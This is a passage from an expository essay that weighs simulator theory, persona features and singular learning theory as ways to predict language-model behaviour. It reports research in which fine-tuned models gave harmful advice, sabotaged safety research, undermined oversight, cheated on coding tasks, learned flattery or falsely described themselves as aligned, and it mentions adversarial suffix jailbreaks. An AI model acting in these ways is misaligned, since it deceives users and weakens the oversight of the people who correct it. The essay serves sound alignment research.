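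Janus compared the network to the laws of physics, which apply to people and rocks alike, whatever anyone wants. When a base model continues a story about a general, it can write him a clever battle plan and then have him lose, because that is how such a story would probably go. The network can write a general who wants to win without wanting anything itself, and it would write the enemy's plan just as readily. A better predictor won't necessarily produce wiser or kinder characters, because it also has to predict the many foolish and cruel people who appear in text.

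In 2023 Murray Shanahan and two colleagues described chatbots in similar terms, as playing a role. In a game of twenty questions, for example, a person picks an object and sticks with it, but a chatbot may not have settled on one. If the user goes back a step and asks for the answer again, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies. They thought the same of the chatbot's character, with many characters possible at the start and fewer as the conversation goes on. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) groups janus and Shanahan together as seeing a pre-trained model as an average over a range of possible characters, and adds that the model doesn't treat them all as equally likely.

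Janus was writing about base models, so the theory needed an account of post-training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offered one in February 2026 in *The persona selection model*. In pre-training, a model learns to imitate many characters, which the paper calls *personas*. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The paper's core claim is that these refinements stay roughly within the space of personas the model already had. On this view, one can predict a chatbot's behavior by asking what the Assistant would do.

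### One line of bad code

Anthropic's researchers describe post-training as Bayesian updating. Every response in the training data is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is:

P(character | response) ∝ P(response | character) × P(character)

McCoy and colleagues used the same rule to work out which answer a model would give. Here the unknown is who is answering.

Suppose a model starts out almost sure that the Assistant is helpful, and then trains on an example in which the Assistant puts a security hole into a user's program without being asked. With invented numbers, the update looks like this:

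| Character | Before | Chance of writing this code | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 98% | 0.1% | 0.00098 | 23% |
| Careless | 1.5% | 5% | 0.00075 | 18% |
| Malicious | 0.5% | 50% | 0.00250 | 59% |

A single example raises the probability of "malicious" from 0.5% to 59%, and a second similar example would raise it to 97%. Malicious people don't limit themselves to programming, so the theory predicts that the model will also start giving harmful answers about medicine or money.

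Now suppose the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class on security, and each of the three characters would comply 95% of the time. Multiplying every row by the same number leaves the characters' relative probabilities unchanged, so the model still assigns a 98% probability to the Assistant being helpful, even though it has trained on the same code.

Like the calculation about ciphers, this one describes the problem and leaves open how the network solves it.

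### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that Jan Betley and colleagues published in 2025. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with a response that contained an undisclosed security hole. They then asked the model about other things. When a user complained of being bored, one answer suggested looking through the medicine cabinet for expired drugs that might make them woozy. Other answers proposed inviting leading Nazis to dinner and claimed that AIs should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of the model's answers were misaligned in this way, whereas the original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

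They also ran a comparison in which the training requests explained that the user needed insecure code to teach a security class. The broad misbehaviour almost disappeared, as the calculation suggests it should.

But the calculation also implies that the model should be practically certain after a handful of examples, whereas GPT-4o still answered most questions normally after 6,000. This could be because malicious people often behave normally, or because training is only roughly Bayesian. Both explanations are reasonable, but neither lets us predict 20% rather than 2% or 90%.

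The effect also occurs outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers to thousands of questions about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When a user needed money quickly, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme. Copies trained on correct answers did not become misaligned. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice did, which fits the theory fairly well, since someone who gives absurd advice may be joking.

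The researchers at OpenAI also produced the effect by reinforcement learning, in which a grader only scored the answers of a reasoning model, o3-mini, and rewarded bad ones. Because a score contains far less information than a written example, they took this as a sign that the model already had some representation of a misaligned character, which the training brought out. In its written reasoning, o3-mini sometimes referred to itself as having a "bad boy persona". Training on only about 200 harmless examples undid the misalignment that came from insecure code, which would be odd if the model had permanently lost its good behaviour.

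Simulator theory links findings across domains better than anything else in research on language models so far. Anyone who accepts it has a reason to check a model's medical advice after changing how the model is trained to program. The theory is much weaker at specifying which other behaviors a change in training should affect. Anthropic reports that when it trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, Claude also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. Wang and colleagues found that a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more inclined to undermine oversight, but not broadly misaligned. One can imagine a character that fits either result, such as a villain for the first and an ambitious employee for the second.

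### Old birds and fictional robots

In a later experiment, Betley's group trained a model to use archaic names for birds. It then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century. For example, it gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct between 1876 and 1889. The group trained another model to respond like the good Terminator from the second Terminator film. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, the model behaved like the evil Terminator from that film.

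The bird result is in some ways better evidence than the insecure code result. Someone who uses 19th-century bird names is quite likely to be from the 19th century, whereas it is debatable what sort of person writes insecure code. Old bird names are also harmless, so an explanation that covered only the spread of bad behaviour might account for the insecure code result but wouldn't account for this one.

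If the Assistant is a character, training the model on descriptions of the Assistant should also be able to change it, even without examples of its behavior. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they later told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, though its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

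This raises the worry that stories about murderous robots teach models how an AI is supposed to behave. Tice and colleagues tested this in 2026 by pre-training models with 6.9 billion weights on text that contained different amounts of writing about AI. Models trained on extra documents about misaligned AI behaved worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

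People who thought of chatbots as characters had been discussing this danger before anyone ran the experiment, so it counts as a prediction. But it isn't a very risky one, because someone who had never heard of simulator theory could also guess that a text predictor will describe AI the way its training text does. The models were also small by current standards, and their developers gave them much less post-training than a commercial chatbot gets.

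### Asking for the bad behaviour

Two teams turned the result about the security class into a training method called *inoculation prompting*. A developer who can't remove a bad habit from the training data instructs the model to show that habit during training, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play.

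In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested the method on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1. Adding the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples removed nearly all of the broad misalignment, while the models still learned the narrow habit. The wording mattered, since a prompt that described the flaws in the code worked but a very similar one that mentioned no flaws did not.

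One of the three sets contained nothing harmful, only questions about taste with eccentric answers, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on it still made the model somewhat misaligned, while training on conventional tastes did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model somehow perceives malice in the odd answers. Perhaps people who claim to love bad recorder playing are often trolls, but this explanation is weak because hardly anyone would have predicted the result from it.

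The team also ran experiments that had little to do with character. They trained a model on answers to maths problems, half in Spanish and half in French, and it then used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish half, the model learned to answer only in French.

Their own explanation, which is simpler than an inference about characters, is that training changes a network more when the text is surprising. If the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish answer from 1% to 90%, training has little left to correct. A further test used an instruction that made sense only to a model that had learned an invented fact. The instruction worked only after the model had learned that fact.

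The two explanations are compatible, since an instruction to be evil makes evil text less surprising. But the second covers Spanish as well as malice and doesn't require the model to infer anything about a person. It also leads to a rule that the other team found independently. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the instructions that most strongly bring out a bad habit before training also best prevent the model from learning it. A developer can therefore test instructions before training and choose the one that brings out the habit most strongly.

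Inoculation also doesn't fully prevent misalignment. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" could still make it broadly misaligned, although this sentence wasn't in the training data and mentions nothing worse than insecure code. They called the result mysterious. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that inoculated versions of GPT-4.1 misbehave even under some harmless instructions. If the training examples had taught the model nothing about the Assistant's character, harmless instructions shouldn't make it misbehave.

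### Looking for characters inside the network

If personas are more than a metaphor, researchers should be able to find them in the network. Wang and colleagues looked for them with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's activity down into many features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of text. They built it from GPT-4o's activity on pre-training text, then used it to compare the model before and after the training on bad advice. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased most, artificially strengthened each one in the original model, and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment.

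The most powerful of the ten features responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. It was active in every misaligned model they examined, and its activity sometimes increased before their ordinary tests detected any misbehaviour.

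In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with four models whose weights are public. Strengthening single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text that activates those features, and kept finding stories about villains and domination. This roughly fits simulator theory, which predicts that the bad character comes from pre-training.

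Both teams changed the features and observed the effects, which matters because a correlation alone doesn't establish a mechanism. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) criticises another paper for claiming to have found the mechanism when it showed only that misaligned models resemble certain characters internally. It also notes that suppressing a trait at one layer during training doesn't always stop a model from acquiring it, so there may be more than one way for the same behaviour to arise.

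Other researchers have looked for the Assistant itself in models' internal activity. For *The Assistant Axis*, they recorded the activity of several models playing 275 roles. Across the roles, the activity varied most along a direction that ran from fantastical characters to helpful professionals and the ordinary Assistant. A similar direction exists in base models, which have had no post-training. When the researchers pushed a model away from the Assistant's end, it became more likely to claim to be someone else. Models also drifted that way without being pushed in long conversations, especially with emotionally vulnerable users or when users asked them to reflect on their own nature. Keeping the activity within its normal range prevented much of the harmful behaviour that followed this drift. The researchers concluded that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to the Assistant.

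The Assistant also isn't quite the same character in every language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compares the direction that represents it in English with its counterparts in other languages, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity is 0.92 for languages with plenty of training text but 0.71 for those with little. A developer who has only checked the Assistant's character in English should be less confident about how it behaves in languages with little training text.

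One finding fits the theory less well. If bad training data only made a model choose a different character, the model should still play a nurse or a judge as well as before. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that misaligned models play such roles less well. When they answered questionnaires in character, they gave more extreme ratings than before, and their answers varied more when they repeated a role. Inside one model, Qwen3-235B, the characters had become less distinct from one another. The training had apparently damaged the model's ability to tell characters apart, as well as changing which one it played. The paper presents this as one aspect of emergent misalignment, not as a full replacement for the persona account.

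### Who saw it coming?

The best-known of these results, including emergent misalignment, the bird names and inoculation prompting, came before Anthropic's account, so Anthropic may have fitted the account to them. Before publishing the emergent misalignment results, Betley's team gave other researchers a list of possible results that included the real ones and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising.

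The most enthusiastic defence of the theory is "Experimental Evidence for Simulator Theory", which RogerDearnaley published on LessWrong in two parts on 23 March 2026. Its author, a former physicist who works on AI safety, compares studying the alignment of language models without simulator theory to doing biology without evolution. The post reviews eight papers and argues that the theory makes most of their results look obvious. It concedes that nobody guided by the theory discovered emergent misalignment, although they could easily have run the experiment a year earlier. Betley's group had read "Simulators" but came across the effect without using the theory.

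RogerDearnaley claims to have made part of the prediction more than a year in advance. In an earlier post, he warned that a model learns deceit and manipulation from human text, and that reinforcement learning will strengthen these habits whenever they earn a higher score. That was a sensible warning, but predicting that a model will deceive more when deceit is rewarded is very different from predicting that a model trained on insecure code will choose Nazis as dinner guests.

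Even with hindsight, the theory doesn't single out the result. The post lists several kinds of people who might keep putting security holes into someone's code, including a spy who would otherwise behave impeccably, a professor's assistant preparing exercises, and an internet troll. Only the troll would give the answers that made the experiment famous, and the author puts the probability of a troll at no more than about 20%.

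A critic of Anthropic's account put the objection more sharply, arguing that most insecure code comes from well-meaning programmers who don't know any better. If the training had produced a clumsy but friendly model, the critic said, defenders of the theory would have claimed that the theory predicted that too. A co-author of the account replied that the code in the experiment doesn't look like honest mistakes. In about a sixth of the examples, for instance, the Assistant lets anyone read, change and run a file, for no apparent reason. The critic answered that lazy programmers do this all the time.

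The invented numbers help to show that the disagreement is about how likely a malicious programmer is to write each example, compared with a careless one. How common malicious programmers are hardly matters. If a malicious programmer is ten times as likely to write each example, three examples favour malice by 1,000 to 1, which is enough to outweigh there being 300 careless programmers for every malicious one. But if careless programmers write such code 5% of the time, and malicious ones only 4% because they don't want to get caught, each example makes carelessness more likely, and the theory predicts the friendly model.

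Researchers could measure this ratio before fine-tuning by showing a base model a description of a careless programmer, or of a malicious one, and recording the probability it gives to the actual code in each case. If these probabilities predicted which training datasets cause emergent misalignment, and how much, the objection would be much weaker. As long as people estimate these probabilities by intuition after seeing the result, simulator theory has the same weakness as the Bayesian models of perception whose priors researchers choose afterwards.

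Some supporters have been frank about this. In *Lenses, Metaphors, and Meaning*, WillPetillo, Herrington and colleagues (2025) distinguish a theory's big predictions, which matter but are hard to check, from small ones that an experiment could settle. Their big predictions are that chatbots will be less likely to pursue alien goals single-mindedly than people had feared, and that misuse may be a larger problem than people had thought. For the small ones, they say only that more research is needed. They wrote this in July, several months after the discovery of emergent misalignment.

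The critic accepted that the bird names were harder to explain away. Some researchers who now defend the theory doubted it until they saw emergent misalignment, so they were not looking for evidence to support what they already believed. The results are evidence that something like personas exists, but weaker evidence that anyone can use the theory to predict the next surprising result.

### A good character, badly played

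Chatbots also do things that no plausible character would do. A model that can solve hard mathematical problems may state that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. In one of Anthropic's examples, a Claude model correctly worked out that 3 + 5 = 8, told the user that this was wrong, and then corrected itself. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues found that adding certain near-gibberish strings of stray brackets and word fragments to the end of a message makes models comply with harmful requests. It is hard to see how such a string could be evidence about a character's personality.

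Anthropic's researchers answer by comparing the network to an author and the Assistant to a character. Suppose a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known any better, but was trying to portray the character in either case. It would be a mistake to interpret the line as the character's only if the number were there for some other purpose, such as a coded message to the reader. The researchers think arithmetic slips are like the author's ignorance. They compare the gibberish to getting the author drunk, because the network is still trying to play the Assistant but does it badly.

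This could well be true, since a network's abilities limit how well it can imitate anyone, and a model can be imitating Einstein even if it does so poorly. But the same explanation can be made to fit any behaviour, because a supporter can count humanlike behaviour as evidence for the theory and call anything else a failed imitation. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) found that models choose their goals differently from people, and that telling them to act as human participants made little difference. The study didn't test simulator theory, but a supporter could attribute this result to poor imitation too.

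The gibberish strings show how loose the explanation is, because simulator theory is compatible with two different accounts of their effect. They might spoil the network's portrayal of the Assistant. Another reader of Anthropic's account suggested that they might instead change the character, with the network taking them as a sign that the Assistant should give in and please the user.

WillPetillo and colleagues distinguish legitimate refinements of a theory from epicycles, the smaller circles that astronomers kept adding to make their Earth-centred model of the planets fit what they saw. A legitimate refinement leads to new testable predictions, whereas an epicycle only accounts for what people already know. By that standard, "a character badly played" is an epicycle until someone can identify a bad performance without looking at the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

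That seems possible in some cases. If a model can't compare 9.11 and 9.9 in any setting, whether as a chatbot, a textbook author or a calculator's display, then it lacks the ability and the Assistant isn't the cause. If it fails only as the Assistant, then ignorance is the wrong explanation. For the gibberish, researchers could check whether the string moves the network's activity along the Assistant Axis, as a change of character should but a mere disturbance might not.

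Anthropic's researchers also qualify their account. They don't claim that the Assistant is the same in every conversation, that the model always stays in character, that it can't learn new skills in post-training, or that personas explain everything it does. Each qualification is sensible, but together they leave few single observations that would count against the account, so it does poorly at ruling out hypotheses. A pattern of behaviour that is competent, consistent and unlike that of any character could still count against it.

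### Harmful models that call themselves aligned

The most awkward result for simulator theory so far comes from April 2026. A malicious character who gives harmful advice should also be malicious when talking about itself. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained copies of Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data. They asked each copy 350 questions that might bring out harmful answers, ten times each, and had another model score the answers. In a separate test, they showed each copy descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and asked 150 times which it resembled more.

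| Training data | Questions with at least one harmful answer in ten | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports and bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The figures in the middle column make the typical answer look more harmful than it was, because a single harmful answer out of ten is enough to count. A model that answered harmfully only 10% of the time would score 65%. Still, the copies trained on legal and security advice were among the most harmful, and they identified as aligned every time.

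The split also appeared in another test. Weckauff and colleagues showed each copy one of its own answers next to an invented one and asked which it was more likely to have written. The copy trained on risky financial advice picked out its own very harmful answers 99% of the time. The copy trained on insecure code picked out 97% of its harmless answers but only 14% of its very harmful ones. A few tests on a different model, Llama 3.1 70B, showed a similar split.

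A defender of the theory could reply that wicked people lie. Someone who secretly sabotages code would claim to be trustworthy and disown the evidence, like the spy on RogerDearnaley's list. But then the copy trained on bad medical advice should lie too, since it also misled users without telling them. The defender would have to explain why a bad lawyer would claim to be good while a bad doctor would openly admit to being bad. The dishonest copies also didn't deny everything. On a direct questionnaire, they rated their own misalignment at 0.28 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the original model rated its own at 0.04.

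Weckauff and colleagues suggest instead that some data change how a model behaves without much changing how it describes itself. In a preliminary analysis, they found that the network represents behavior and self-description in nearly unrelated directions. This is similar to the personality questionnaire results, in which models' self-descriptions had little to do with what they did. If the suggestion is right, "the Assistant's character" isn't one thing that explains both behavior and self-description.

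The result doesn't refute the persona selection model, which allows for several different Assistants. But it makes the theory somewhat less useful, because the appeal of thinking in terms of characters is that people can infer the other traits from one. It also matters in practice, because a developer who checked these models for misalignment by asking them would have passed half.

### Is anyone behind the Assistant?

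Anthropic treats it as an open question whether a chatbot could still surprise a developer who perfectly understood the Assistant's personality. Its researchers describe a range of possible answers.

In one extreme view, the network is like a computer's operating system, the Assistant is like a person in a simulation running on it, and only the person has goals. Making a chatbot safe would then amount to giving the Assistant a good character. In the opposite view, which is popular in AI safety circles, the network is a *shoggoth*, a shapeless monster from the stories of H. P. Lovecraft, and the Assistant is its friendly mask. Giving the Assistant a good character would then guarantee very little, because the shoggoth has its own aims and could drop the mask some day.

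There are possibilities in between. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to keep users talking for as long as possible. The network might learn to play several cheerful characters and switch between them whenever the user seems bored. The system as a whole would then behave as if it wanted to keep the user talking, even though none of the characters wants that.

A similar mechanism could deceive people even if none of the characters is dishonest. Suppose a network can play Alice, who knows everything up to 2025, and Bob, who knows nothing after 2020, and its developers train it to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play a version of Alice who lies. Or it might play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob, who really doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, someone who examined the characters for dishonesty would find none.

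Anthropic's researchers tested whether the Assistant's preferences have any influence when the Assistant isn't talking. In one message they wrote, a *user* offers two tasks and flips a coin to choose between them, with heads for a simple probability problem and tails for planning to poison a city's water supply. They stopped the message just before the result and let Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. They made 50 such messages from 25 pairs of tasks, using each pair twice with heads and tails swapped. Claude generally favoured the outcome the Assistant would have preferred, while the base model it came from treated the two sides of the coin about equally.

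So the trained network is no longer a neutral predictor, because a neutral predictor would give heads and tails equal probability. The network may have acquired preferences of its own, as on the shoggoth view, the Assistant's traits may have spread to the other characters it imitates, or it may have learned to tell stories that turn out well for the Assistant. Anthropic's researchers don't think the experiment shows which explanation is correct.

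They expect most goals to belong to personas mainly because a network that can already imitate thousands of purposeful people has little need to learn purposeful behaviour from scratch. Evolution similarly adapted the forelimbs of early land animals into wings and flippers instead of growing new limbs. Studies that compare models before and after post-training also find that the two versions share nearly all their features, with fewer than 1% new in one case.

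Critics reply that this depends on how much post-training a model gets. Networks have learned to play chess and Go better than any human without seeing any human games, so reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without a character to imitate. Some expect that with enough of it, the Assistant will gradually stop resembling anyone in the training text, and that distinguishing the character from the network will then make little sense. Anthropic shares some of this concern. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and the company expects it to keep growing, though its researchers hadn't found that the persona account became less useful that year.

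Researchers could turn the Olympics example into an experiment by training one model in which Alice lies and another that switches to Bob. They could then check whether a detector that picks up the lie in the first model also responds to the second. If it doesn't, a search for dishonest characters will miss some kinds of deception, and developers will need a way to look for the switch itself.

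## Can the mathematics of learning predict what a model will do?

Under simulator theory, people have to guess how likely a careless or a malicious programmer is to write a given piece of code. Several groups of researchers hope to replace such guesses with calculations. They try to work out what a network will learn, given the network, its data and the rule that adjusts its weights, without assuming that it imitates anyone.

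### A mechanics of learning

The most confident statement of this hope comes from Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They call the theory they expect *learning mechanics*. They are optimistic because nothing about training is hidden. Four ingredients determine it: the architecture of the network, the data, the task (usually to reduce some loss) and the learning rule. In its simplest form, the learning rule is

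new weights = old weights − *η* × slope of the loss

where *η*, the learning rate, sets the size of each step. The difficulty is that billions of weights affect one another.

Simon and colleagues give five reasons to think that a theory is emerging anyway:

1. Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly. A network without any nonlinear operations, for instance, learns the strongest patterns in its data first and the weaker ones later. Real networks also tend to learn simple things first.
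2. Very large networks are easier to describe if one imagines them as infinitely wide, much as the gas laws assume an infinite number of particles.
3. Some overall measurements follow simple laws.
4. Researchers increasingly understand the settings that engineers used to find by trial and error. They have worked out how to scale a network so that a learning rate tuned on a small model also suits a large one.
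5. Different networks often learn similar things. Two image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

The best-known simple laws are *scaling laws*, which relate a model's loss to its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that when data is plentiful, a language model's loss is proportional to *N*^(−0.076), where *N* is roughly the number of weights. Increasing the number of weights tenfold therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.076), or 0.84. A loss of 3.0 would fall to 2.52 in a model ten times as large, and to 2.11 in one a hundred times as large.

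A company can use such a law to estimate the loss of an expensive model from a few cheap ones. But the exponent 0.076 comes from fitting a line to experiments. Simon and colleagues say that no theory can yet reliably predict these exponents from the data and the architecture, and that nobody knows why the loss follows a power law. The fitted numbers also depend on details of training. In 2022 a team at DeepMind ran similar experiments with different learning-rate schedules and concluded that, as compute budgets grow, companies should increase the amount of training data much faster than Kaplan's team had recommended.

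Theorists understand another law better. In experiments, the sharpest curvature of a network's loss rises during training until it reaches about 2/*η*, where *η* is the learning rate, and then stays near that value. Suppose the loss along one direction is ½*hx*², where *x* is the distance from the best value and *h* is the curvature. Each training step multiplies *x* by 1 − *ηh*. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 15, the factor is −0.5, so *x* changes sign and halves in size at every step. With a curvature of 25, the factor is −1.5, so *x* grows in size instead. The boundary between shrinking and growing is at *h* = 2/*η*, which is 20 here. Theorists have since explained that the curvature stays near this boundary because the swings back and forth push the weights towards flatter regions.

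The number 2/*η* follows from the learning rule without any fitting, which is rare in research on language models. But the law applies most directly to training that uses all the data at every step, and companies train language models on small batches with more complicated rules. A model's sharpest curvature also has no obvious connection to anything a user would notice, such as whether the model will praise a bad poem.

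### Physics, biology or evolution?

Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics will become the physics of neural networks. They compare mechanistic interpretability, which looks for meaningful parts inside trained networks, to biology. OpenAI's search for the "toxic persona" feature is an example of mechanistic interpretability. They compare the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology, and accept that learning mechanics is the farthest from it.

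They also compare learning mechanics to evolution, because it could explain how the mechanisms inside a network arose. Biologists often use evolution to predict traits but rarely use particle physics, and Nettle and Scott-Phillips made a similar point about quantum mechanics in psychology. If learning mechanics turns out to be like physics, it could be complete and correct and still do little to help predict what a chatbot will say. To play the role of evolution, it would have to explain which traits a network acquires, as well as how fast its loss falls.

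Some people doubt that such a theory is possible, since researchers have looked for one for decades. Simon and colleagues reply that the successes of deep learning are recent, that many more people now work on the problem, and that major sciences usually took several decades to develop. They answer those who think language models are too complicated by saying that partial theories, such as the rule for learning rates, are already useful. They tell those who want a theory of data instead that both are necessary.

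These replies are reasonable. The reply to the worry that AI will work out the theory before people do is weaker. Its first part, that human experts will more likely work together with AI, is a forecast about a fast-changing field rather than an argument. Its second part is that people will need a theory they can understand if they want to oversee AI systems, and this holds no matter who discovers the theory.

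### Simple solutions and accurate ones

*Singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed over more than two decades, bears more directly on behaviour because it compares different solutions to the same task. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out that two networks that do equally well on their training data might behave differently on other kinds of data, and that tests resembling the training data won't reveal how much.

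The central quantity is the *free energy* of a solution:

free energy ≈ *nL* + *k* log *n*

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *L* the solution's average loss and *k* its complexity, and log is the natural logarithm. The solution with the lower free energy is more probable, given the data. (In Friston's terms, this free energy is the surprise of the whole training set, under all the weight settings close to the solution.)

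The complexity *k*, which researchers call the learning coefficient, measures how tightly the data constrain the weights. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) illustrates it with a model whose output depends only on the sum of two weights. Raising the first weight by 0.3 and lowering the second by 0.3 leaves the output unchanged. Each direction in which the data constrain the weights normally adds ½ to *k*, and a free direction adds nothing, so *k* is ½ here even though the model has two weights. Far more settings of the weights produce a simple solution than a complex one, because a simple solution leaves many directions free.

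Suppose a company trains a model to comment on users' ideas. One solution is to agree with everybody, which is simple (*k* = 20) but sometimes wrong (*L* = 0.15). Another is to agree only when the user is right, which is more complex (*k* = 100) but more accurate (*L* = 0.10). With these invented numbers, the free energies are:

| Training examples | Always agree | Agree only when the user is right |
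|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 288 | 791 |
| 10,000 | 1,684 | 1,921 |
| 15,400 | 2,503 | 2,504 |
| 100,000 | 15,230 | 11,151 |

Flattery is more probable until there are about 15,400 examples. The two solutions break even when 0.05*n* = 80 log *n*, that is, when *n*/log *n* = 1,600. The change is abrupt, because a difference in free energy is the logarithm of the odds. At 15,000 examples the odds favour flattery by more than 200 million to one, and at 16,000 they favour the honest solution by more than 100 billion to one. (The formula leaves out some smaller terms, so real odds would differ.)

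The company would therefore get what it asked for with enough data, but it may not have enough. It would need more if fewer examples distinguished between the two solutions. If users are wrong in so few examples that the average difference in loss is 0.00005 instead of 0.05, the honest solution needs about 27 million examples to catch up.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that even if thousands of pages of instructions specified good behaviour perfectly, a network could still take this kind of shortcut and learn something simpler that matches the instructions nearly all the time.

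### From Bayesian theory to real training

The formula describes Bayesian inference, in which every setting of the weights has a probability. Ordinary training follows one path of small adjustments and may end at weights that aren't especially probable. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, call the link between the two a hypothesis with some theoretical and experimental support. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and only "conjecturally related" to ordinary training.

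In one supporting experiment, Liam Carroll and colleagues trained small networks on a statistical task. The networks first approached a general method with a low estimated *k*, and later switched to memorising the cases in their training data, which had a higher *k* and a lower loss. The formula predicts this order if more training works like more data.

Wang and Murfet tested whether they could control which solution a network learns. Their networks had to judge sequences of brackets. A network could check that every bracket closes properly, or just check that the numbers of opening and closing brackets match. Both methods get every training example right, but they give different answers for "())(", which has equal numbers but isn't properly nested. Wang and Murfet calculated how each training example affects the complexity of each method, then made one method more complex by changing how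 often the examples appeared. As they predicted, this changed the share of networks that learned each method. They call this approach *patterning*.

This is an impressive result for the theory, since both methods had the same loss and differed only in complexity. It also closely resembles the problem of the flattering model, where two solutions agree on most of the data and a developer wants the network to learn a particular one. But the bracket task has an exact definition of a correct answer, so nobody has to estimate it.

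### Singular learning theory in language models

Most applications to language models so far measure something inside the model. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) reports that in the Pythia models, whose weights are public, estimates of *k* closely track how far one can compress a model. This suggests that *k* measures a real kind of complexity. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) uses related measurements to find hundreds of patterns that a model with 14 million weights had learned, such as the ends of sentences and mathematical notation.

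Ji and colleagues checked whether these measurements agree with what parts of a model do. They first removed parts of Pythia-1B to find which ones help it match brackets. Then they followed all 144 parts through 154 stages of training. When a part became more important for the task, its weights generally became more tightly constrained, with a typical correlation of 0.51. Much of this correlation came from a trend that the whole model shared, though some other measures did distinguish between parts.

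They also found a problem with the standard way of estimating *k*, which is to disturb the weights slightly and measure how much the loss rises. In a model of this size, the usual settings move each weight by several times its own value, which changes the predictions. Settings strict enough to prevent that produce an estimate that reflects only the researchers' starting assumptions. Earlier estimates for large models may therefore be less reliable than they seemed.

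The application closest to behaviour concerns *reward models*, which score answers so that reinforcement learning can train a chatbot to produce better ones. Reward models tend to give higher scores to long answers with headings and lists, and chatbots learn to write that way. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried to remove this bias from a reward model with 9 billion parameters. They calculated how giving more or less weight to each training example would affect the model's accuracy, then retrained it on the reweighted data.

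| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer has the fancier style | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Both answers have the same style | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Wrong answer has the fancier style | 42.4% | 56.6% |

When the wrong answer looked better, the original model did worse than chance, which is 50%. After retraining, it did somewhat better than chance, and its overall accuracy hardly changed. The calculated weights also reduced the bias in models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, without being recalculated. When the retrained model did worse on a group of safety questions, the researchers traced most of the decline to a small class of training examples and confirmed this by removing them.

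This shows that the mathematics can be useful for a model of practical size. However, Wang and colleagues started from a benchmark that already measured the bias and tried to improve results on it, rather than predicting the bias from the theory. On a second benchmark, accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points. A rival method that doesn't use singular learning theory improved results on the hardest comparisons by up to 13.2 points in another reward model, compared with 14.2 here. The success therefore isn't strong evidence for singular learning theory in particular.

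### Learning from the prompt

A language model can also learn from its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called *in-context learning*. If a prompt contains a few English words with their translations into an invented language, for example, the model can often continue the pattern. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tried to predict which strategy a network will use to learn this way, using Anderson's rational analysis as McCoy and colleagues did.

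In one of the three tasks, a network predicts the next ball drawn from an urn based on the previous draws. During training, the draws come from a fixed set of urns. The network can memorise these urns and identify which one the balls came from, or learn a general method that works for any urn.

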